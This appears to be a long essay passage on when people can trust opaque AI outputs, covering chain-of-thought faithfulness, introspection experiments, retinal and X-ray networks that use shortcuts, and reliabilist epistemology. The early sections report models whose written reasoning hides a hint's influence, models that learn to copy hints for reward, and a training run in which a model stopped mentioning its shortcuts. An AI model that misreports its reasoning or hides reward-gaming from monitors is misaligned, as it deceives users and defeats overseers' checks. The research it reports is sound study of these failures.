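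Later tests usually plant a hint, and *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The researchers choose questions that the model gets right without help, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. The researchers count how often the model switches to that answer, and a second model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those. Its score is 10 out of 40, or 25%, because the other 160 questions, on which the hint had no visible effect, don't count.

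In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another placed the answer in data attached to the question. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39%. These scores are low, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts.

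Training can create the problem even in simple arithmetic. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for right answers to sums that came with hints, 75% of which were correct. A model that always copies the hint gets about 75% of these sums right without being able to add. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often but seldom mentioned any hint. Someone who read its working would have thought it was doing arithmetic, and might have expected the same accuracy on sums without hints. The researchers tried four changes to the training, and each made the model mention hints substantially more often.

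Users often give hints without meaning to. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a hint in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. The researchers collected cases where this hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, and discarded only three because the reasoning acknowledged it. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that she suspects measles, and it replies with a page of reasoning that concludes the illness is measles. She may think she has a second opinion when the reply partly repeats her own. She can still check the reasons it gives, but she shouldn't treat its agreement as further evidence.

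Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model defends the same answer to a question and its reverse. If it says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments is bad, and the real reason for its answers may be a tendency to say yes. Reasoning models were more faithful on the whole, but not entirely.

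All of these tests infer what happened inside the model from its outputs. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank pointed out in 2024 that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works. An explanation that mentions a hint may still misstate how much the hint influenced the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish results from several tests, because no single test detects every way written reasoning can fail.

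### When the model needs to write things down

Claude explained its addition only after it had answered 95, so the explanation couldn't have caused that answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be part of the cause, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and each piece becomes input for the next. If a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally, it can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, as a person does with long division.

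The best defence of written reasoning is that it is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in work summarised by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model can be influenced by a hint, such as a professor's opinion, without writing anything down, so hint tests may exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is on hard problems.

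To test whether a model needs its written reasoning, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the final answer changed. Models sometimes still gave the right answer, which suggests that they had not depended on the text. *Lie to Me* concludes from this and similar work that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, so there is no single figure for how faithful a model is.

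The defence is convincing for the steps a model writes down and uses. It is weaker for omissions, because a model can need every line of its working and still leave out why it chose that approach. Even on a hard problem, a model may not do the work it claims to do. For example, Claude couldn't compute the cosine of 23423 directly, and it made up a value.

A model's written reasoning can become less informative if training penalises what it contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. A model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

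Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

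This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Someone who had found the model's reasoning informative early in training would have been wrong to rely on that record later, and could not have discovered the problem from any single piece of reasoning.

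### Concepts planted in the activations

Claude might have given the wrong account of its addition because it had no access to its internal computation, or because it had some access and didn't use it. Conversation alone can't show which explanation is right, because training texts are full of people describing their thoughts and a model can imitate those descriptions.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, that tested whether a model would notice known concepts planted in its activations. To find the pattern for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations when someone asked the model about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the activations during a new conversation. He had told the model that he might plant a "thought" and asked it to say whether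 it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the planted concept, identified it correctly, and reported noticing something before it had written the word. Without the last condition, a model could write about dust and then infer from its own text that someone had planted "dust". Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. Planting concepts also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

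These figures make a positive report much more informative than a denial. Suppose the researcher plants a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model reports one in 20% of those 50 and in none of the others. All 10 of its positive reports are then correct, but 40 of the 90 trials in which it reports nothing (44%) also contain a concept.

The reports also became much rarer when Lindsey did not explain the experiment. He asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and only two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the planted concept. Sometimes a concept affected what the model wrote while it denied noticing anything. With "ocean" planted, it wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

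Another experiment tested whether the model could tell which of its words it had intended. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended on its earlier activations, and altering them could make it claim an intention it had never had.

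Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the detection test with many different prompts and again found moderate success and no false reports. Detection was strongest in models given the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the ability seems to come mostly from that training. Other researchers repeated the test on models with published weights. These models could often tell that something was wrong but couldn't say what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, when Lindsey planted random patterns at high strength, Opus 4.1 detected 9 out of 100, but the words it gave for them showed no discernible pattern.

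Models can therefore sometimes report on their own activations, which is evidence that not all their talk about themselves is imitation. But naming one strong, artificial concept is much easier than describing how two paths combined to produce a sum. To explain its addition correctly, Claude would have had to report several steps that occurred together before it wrote anything, and these experiments give no reason to expect that it could.

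### People who misreport their reasons

People also give reasons that did not influence them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by naming a plausible cause, without observing the actual one. Claude's explanation of its addition fits this description well.

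The defence of written reasoning has a parallel in psychology. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. The shoppers, like Claude, explained themselves afterwards.

The comparison shows that it is too strict to require that a machine's stated reasons caused its answer before anyone can gain a justified belief from them. By that standard, people would often be unable to learn from each other's arguments. A lawyer's argument can be good even if she took the case for the money. If a shopper said that the pair of stockings on the right had a tighter knit, a friend could examine both pairs and find that they were the same. What the friend is justified in believing depends on the stockings, not on why the shopper chose that pair. Likewise, a reader can check Claude's explanation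 of 36 + 59 by doing the arithmetic, however Claude reached its answer.

The comparison with people gives much less support for trusting a model's stated reasons when nobody can check them. A model's reports are no more accurate because people also misreport their reasons. At most, people's errors show that they should trust each other less. We also know a good deal about when human reports fail. People are poor at detecting the effect of position on a choice, but they can usually say whether they looked in the child's mouth. And a pupil who learns to add at school usually learns the method and its explanation together, so it isn't surprising if she adds the way she describes. If Lindsey and colleagues are right that Claude learned the two separately, we have less reason to expect its description to be true.

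A patient who asks a doctor why she suspects measles can't see into her brain either. If she says she saw white spots in his mouth, he believes her because people are generally reliable about what they have just seen, and a colleague can look for the spots too. When a chatbot gives white spots in a photograph as its reason, a colleague can look at the photograph. But if the chatbot says that the overall pattern of the case suggested measles, the colleague has nothing to look at. The patient would have to rely on how often the chatbot's diagnoses are right, which he could do without hearing its reason.

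## Eye photographs from which a network reads a patient's sex

A chatbot offers reasons for its answers, but many medical networks give only an answer, so users have little reason to rely on one except its record. A network that reads a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is an unusually clear case. Eye doctors examine these photographs for disease, but they can't tell the patient's sex from them, and until recently they knew of no sign to look for.

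### Sex, age and heart disease from one photograph

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most had attended American clinics that screen people for diabetic eye disease, and the rest had joined UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each network had 22 million parameters, and the team averaged the outputs of ten networks. They tested the averaged outputs on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 other patients from the clinics.

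For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both groups. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen man's photograph gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network would get 1. The share of photographs that the network classifies correctly is usually lower than the AUC. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% correct.

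The networks also estimated the age of people in UK Biobank with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age for everyone. Another network predicted who would have a major heart problem within five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator and 0.66 for age alone, so part of its performance may come from signs of age in the photograph.

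### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the team treat as a social rather than a biological category. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can see race in an X-ray, but the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. They also did well on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data.

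The team then tested possible explanations. In some tests, they gave a simple statistical model only the suspected clue, to see whether the clue was enough. In others, they removed the clue from the image and trained a network on what was left, to see whether the network needed the clue.

| Suspected clue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Body mass index without the image | 0.55 |
| Illness | Diagnoses without the image | 0.52–0.61 |
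| Breast density and age | Both without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, illness and build together | All four without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Image with its brightest parts dimmed | 0.945–0.960 for Black patients |
| Fine detail | Image reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine also did well, so differences in equipment can't fully explain the results. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and most squares alone gave more than 0.75. Some networks still succeeded after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell it was an X-ray.

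These tests show that none of the listed clues is the whole explanation. The team acknowledge that a combination of clues, including some nobody has listed, could still explain the result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a study of heart ultrasound videos in which predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

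### The search for the signs

To look for the source of the sex predictions, Poplin's team used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a network. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map shows at most which region matters, and doesn't identify the feature in that region that the network uses to predict sex.

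*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict sex without a deep network. It uses a simple formula based on 42 measurements of each photograph, such as the shape of the disc, the colour around it and the angles of the main blood vessels. The formula gives the right sex for 80.4% of people over 40. Women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener area around the disc. In children, accuracy rose from 56.3% at age 8.5 to 73.1% at 11.5, which may reflect the effect of sex hormones. But researchers chose these measurements based on what they already knew about eyes, and a network may use different features. Yamashita and colleagues say that the features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive.

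Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, started from a network instead. They used heat maps and similar tools only as a source of hypotheses, which they turned into measurements. They tested these on 100 photographs and retested the promising ones on 400 others. The second round was necessary because about one in 20 measurements unrelated to sex will pass a standard statistical test by chance. Of 14 hypotheses, nine passed the first round and five the second, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. For example, men had a darker ring around the optic disc and more branches in their blood vessels.

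The differences are small. If the measurements follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man has a darker ring than a randomly chosen woman in about 57% of pairs. If the five signs were independent, combining them would identify the man in about 65% of pairs. Four of the five describe the blood vessels, so they overlap, and the real figure is probably lower. Poplin's networks identified the man in 97% of pairs. The signs researchers have found are therefore real, but they don't explain why such networks are so accurate.

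A network may combine many weak signs, as people do with faces. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* points out that people judge whether a face is male or female from many cues that are individually unreliable, and that they find it hard to say how they do it.

*Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2026) reports a network that estimates age to within 2.85 years. In women, both the network's heat maps and a separate genetic analysis pointed to the blood vessels, which is better evidence than a heat map alone. *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026), from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, describes a network that researchers there trained to tell the sex of patients with diabetic eye disease. They first matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity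 of disease so that the network couldn't use those differences.

People can learn the signs that Delavari's team found. The Centre for Brain Health reports that 26 eye doctors and 31 other people averaged 50% before training, no better than guessing, and that both groups could identify sex afterwards. A trained doctor can say that the ring is dark and that men tend to have darker rings, which is a reason to think the patient is a man. But this reason is much weaker than the network's record, so if she had only the photograph, she would do better to believe the network than to rely on the reasons she can state.

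### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken-sexer

A reliabilist could say that it is enough for the network to be usually right, so the doctor needs neither the signs nor the record. Philosophers have tested this idea with stories about people who have a reliable source but no evidence that it is reliable.

BonJour argues that when Norman, the clairvoyant, believes that the President is in New York, his belief is no better than a lucky guess from his own point of view. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief, so it can't support his belief about the President. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell the thought about the President came from nowhere, and it is irrational of him to keep believing it.

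The philosopher Keith Lehrer replaced the strange power with a machine. A surgeon operates on Mr Truetemp and secretly implants a tiny device that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from and never checks them. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer holds that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that his information is correct.

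Chicken-sexers are the usual example on the other side. Many people would say that chicken-sexers know which chicks are male, even though they can't explain how they tell. The real skill is less mysterious than philosophers suggest. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Maggie Shiffrar taught novices which shape to look for, and the novices then sorted photographs of chicks about as well as experts.

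A doctor who has read Poplin's results has evidence that her source is reliable, which Norman and Truetemp lack. Truetemp could get such evidence by checking his thoughts against a thermometer for a month. A receptionist who sees "female" on a form, without knowing that a network put it there or whether such entries are usually right, is much closer to Truetemp's original position.

The chicken-sexer can find out which chicks grow into hens, so he may know how often he is right, just as the doctor knows how often the network is right. But he can tell the chicks apart himself, while the doctor can't see any difference between male and female retinas. The doctor is more like a farmer who buys chicks from the chicken-sexer because he is usually right.

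Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, use a similar example from the philosopher Richard Feldman to support reliabilism about beliefs. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert has a reliable skill that she can't fully explain, so only the expert's belief is justified. Smart and colleagues imagine her saying that she knows what the bird is because she is an expert. But her expertise is a reason to trust her judgement, and she is aware of it, so the example doesn't separate her reliability from her knowledge that she is reliable.

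The reliabilist Alvin Goldman replied to BonJour that Norman should have doubted his belief, because people with such a power would normally find some evidence of it. Likewise, an eye doctor who heard a network's verdict on a patient's sex in 2017, without knowing the network's track record, would have had good reason to doubt it, because she knew of nothing in the photograph that could reveal sex. The track record removes that doubt. Goldman's reply lets reliabilists explain Norman's case without giving up their view, but it also means that a user of a surprising network will often need evidence about the network.

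### Computational reliabilism

The best-developed reliabilist account of opaque computation began with simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take opacity to be the inability to access and check every step of a justification. In their example, someone who understands a processor's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", so the program isn't opaque to her. Nobody can do this for a large simulation, so if justification required it, nobody would be justified in believing the results.

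Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement. They argue that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. They compare this with Goldman's example of a good espresso machine, which makes it likely that the next cup will be good. They list four sources of reliability: checks of the program and its results, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

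Their account of opacity suits simulations better than networks. The steps of a climate simulation follow from equations about air and water, so someone who checked them all would have partly justified the result. Someone who checked every multiplication in the retina network would know only that the computer had done its arithmetic correctly. They would still lack most of the grounds for believing that the patient is a woman, because those grounds are not in the calculations.

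In his later work, Durán extends the theory to machine learning. He holds that an output is justified if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that tends to give true outputs. He doesn't think a high score is enough to show that an algorithm is reliable. His example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, but Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a person a criminal on that basis. He therefore sorts the evidence of reliability into three kinds of indicator, each of which can be applied to the retina network.

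**Technical performance** includes accuracy, testing and tolerance of new kinds of data. Poplin's networks did very well on people who were not in the training data, though these people came from the same two sources. Other networks have done less well. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 for sex in a mixed group of hospital patients. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that a network by Korot and colleagues was right for 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data, but 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. Researchers can also misreport results, as Yamashita and colleagues do when they cite Poplin's AUC of 0.97 as an accuracy of 97%.

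**Scientific practice** concerns the connection between an algorithm and established knowledge. Durán calls an algorithm without such a connection "just a bunch of data analysis". Poplin's network fits this description because its designers built in nothing about how men's and women's eyes differ. Durán makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs scientists later assess against a larger body of knowledge. The network has some claim to this exception because of the work of Yamashita's and Delavari's teams, although the signs they found don't explain its accuracy.

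The race networks challenge this requirement more strongly. Durán objects that criminality is a social concept and that Wu and Zhang ignored the theories about it. Race is a social category too, and no theory explains how it could show in an X-ray. But the networks did well at several hospitals, so a researcher seems justified in believing their predictions of the race patients would report. A better objection to Wu and Zhang may be that their network predicted which collection a photograph belonged to, and nobody had shown that it would work on people outside those collections.

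**Social assessment** covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant experts. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Since then, several teams have trained networks to tell sex from such photographs, usually with lower scores than Poplin's. Researchers now take it for granted that networks can do this and disagree mainly about how.

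Together, the indicators support a belief about a patient's sex when the patient and the camera resemble those in the tests. Durán accepts such limits. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that gave cancer advice. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. But he gives no rule for weighing one indicator against another, so careful people could disagree about whether a network with high scores and little theory behind it is reliable.

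### Believing a result and acting on it

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine. They first argue that transparency can't solve the problem by itself. To make a black box transparent, researchers build a second algorithm that displays what the first one did, but users then need a reason to believe the display. Poplin's heat maps, for example, came from separate, smaller networks, which may not have used the same signs as the large ones.

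Durán and Jongsma then imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, they say, medical staff are justified in believing the dose is right, even though no one can follow the calculation. Doctors already use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work.

Doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's result and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors and patients still have to deliberate.

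Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief, but they argue that when an institution's decisions seriously affect people, those people must also be able to contest the decisions, and someone must be accountable for them. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and the program's reliability doesn't settle whether the score is wrong in their case. Smart and colleagues want institutions to surround such programs with human procedures that allow a challenge.

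This is an objection to treating reliability as sufficient grounds for deploying a system, and Durán largely agrees with it. He and Jongsma hold that the question of belief comes before the moral question, and they want human experts to make the final decision. Opacity is also not always the cause of the problem. A simple points table that anyone could read would also leave out extenuating circumstances if it had no column for them.

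Opacity does make it harder for a human expert to provide that protection. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, then kept its parameters fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network had picked up information about race without being trained to. They warn that if such a network misdiagnosed Black patients because it relied on race, radiologists looking at the same images couldn't tell. Having a doctor review each result would therefore not be enough. Someone would have to compare the network's errors across groups of patients, which requires more detailed records.

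### External to the algorithm, or to the user

Durán calls his theory externalist because the indicators lie outside the algorithm, while transparency depends on what happens inside it. But externalism in epistemology concerns what lies outside the *believer's* access, which is a different distinction. The user has no access to the 22 million parameters inside the algorithm, but she can read the test results, which are outside it, in an article.

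A doctor who cites the indicators reasons that the network was usually right when researchers tested it on thousands of similar patients, and that since it has now classified this patient as female, the patient is probably a woman. An internalist can accept every step of this reasoning. The doctor's belief is justified by inference from grounds about the source, like the father's belief about measles.

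Durán and Formanek come close to admitting this. They say that ordinary reliabilism can't explain why scientists put so much effort into checking simulations, because it doesn't require people to know that their methods are reliable. So they bring back a requirement that reliabilists usually reject: a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable must give reasons for thinking so. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which discusses their theory, makes a similar demand of people who act on a computer's results, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

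Durán could reply that the network's reliability justifies the belief, and that the indicators only let people show that it is justified. The receptionist, who knows nothing about the network, would then be justified too. This view is properly externalist, but it faces the objections raised with the Norman and Truetemp cases. Durán could avoid them by requiring that the receptionist, or someone she has reason to trust, know the indicators, but he would then be relying on grounds about the source.

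Externalism may still be needed to justify trusting the checks. Durán and Formanek grant that the checks must be reliable too, and they can't say where this chain ends. The researchers who counted the network's correct answers relied on their eyesight and memory without first proving them reliable. But so does anyone who counts anything, so the problem isn't specific to beliefs that come from networks.

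The two views differ on whether a doctor is justified when she has good evidence that the network is reliable but it isn't. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, the network's accuracy on its photographs drops to 50%, and nobody has had any reason to suspect this. By Durán's definition, the doctor is not justified in believing the network's next answer, because the algorithm is no longer reliable for these photographs. If her justification comes from what she knows about the source, she is justified until she has reason to doubt that the network's past record still applies.

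## Chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

A clinic that buys a new camera may have no reason to suspect that its network's track record no longer applies. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in networks they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images, but they did so partly by telling the hospitals apart.

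### High scores at two hospitals

The team had 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images came from people too ill to travel to the radiology department. The label was also applied more broadly there, to any X-ray whose report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

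A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each hospital's patients alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. If it had relied only on signs of pneumonia, it should not have done so much better on the two groups combined than on either one.

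The difference in disease rates explains how the mixture helped. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. If we pair a test patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, then in about 73% of pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and the team measured 0.861 for a program of this kind.

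A network that the team trained to identify where an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 squares on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The team later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one set of images was stored with light and dark reversed.

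These results show that the information was available, but they don't show that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
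|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what we would expect if the networks had learned to use the hospital to predict the disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on something that goes with the right answer in its training data but is not what it is supposed to detect.

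### From COVID-19 detectors to current networks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that these teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave's team trained networks the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from NIH. When they tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

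They then edited images to see what the networks were using. Pasting in the left–right marker from a COVID-positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, although this only changes how the patient seems to be positioned. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable networks, and shortcut learning was a major reason for that lack.

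Newer networks take shortcuts as well. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to real X-rays, then tested widely used networks on the edited images. These included two foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. All the networks also gave higher scores for diseases that had not been added. Even in the foundation model that did this least, adding a lung mass moved a typical patient up by 20 to 58 percentile points for the other diseases. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart unprompted, but that would not explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the scores for hernia.

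Here the shortcut is another disease rather than a hospital's token, so the networks may be responding partly to how ill someone looks. When Cooke and colleagues added edited images to a network's training data, most of these effects disappeared, and its AUC on outside data improved for five of six diseases. But the network then tended to underrate a disease when another was present.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels, and warns that a shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every network built on it. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2026) looks for similar problems in videos of gallbladder surgery, where the equipment in view can reveal the answer.

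### Which process has to be reliable?

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask reliabilists which process has to be reliable for a belief to be justified. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The chain of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a *type* of process has one, and this chain belongs to countless types. One type is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is judging a tree's species from a characteristic view of its leaves, which is more reliable. A third, identifying a tree behind a solid obstacle, usually fails, although in Smith's case the obstacle was a pane of glass.

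Conee and Feldman say that reliabilists need a general rule for picking the relevant type, rather than a choice made case by case to fit our intuitions. The rule's verdicts have to be plausible, and it can't bring in another theory of justification under a new name, as it would if the relevant type were "belief based on adequate evidence". They look for such a rule in common sense, science and the context of the conversation, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak". According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, it is still unsettled whether any reply succeeds.

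Zech's team set the pneumonia network's cut-off to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening test should, which meant accepting many false alarms.

| Patients tested | Share of "pneumonia" verdicts that were right | Share of "no pneumonia" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 27.9% | 99.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 49.1% | 94.2% |
| NIH | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| Indiana | 1.3% | 99.9% |

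Suppose the network flags a patient at NIH. Its verdict belongs to one type that is right 27.9% of the time and another that is right 1.5%. The narrower type seems the better guide, but we could narrow it further, to NIH patients over 80 or to those X-rayed on a certain machine. If we narrowed it to this patient alone, the success rate would be either 0% or 100%.

A doctor who reasons from the network's record faces the same question, because her premise is that the network is usually right in cases *of this kind*. Some philosophers therefore argue that every plausible theory of justification has a generality problem. But the doctor has a workable answer. She can use the narrowest group of cases for which she has good figures, and change the group when she learns something relevant. A reliabilist can't simply adopt this answer, because it makes justification depend on what the doctor knows.

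### Defeaters that the user can't see

Opacity makes the choice of type harder. Smith can see that the obstacle in front of her is glass, but the user of an X-ray network can't see whether a high score came from a shadow on the lung or from a metal token. The two processes have very different success rates. Judging by the hospital gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed patients but 0.5, the same as guessing, among patients from a single hospital.

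Loughrist (2021), in *Defeaters and the generality problem*, connects this choice with defeaters. When someone with good eyesight looks through a blizzard, the relevant process is seeing in a blizzard, which is unreliable. Loughrist argues that defeaters work the same way, because the relevant process type for a person who has one is unreliable. A doctor who learned that a score came from the token would have a defeater. If a colleague had made the diagnosis, the doctor could have asked what it was based on.

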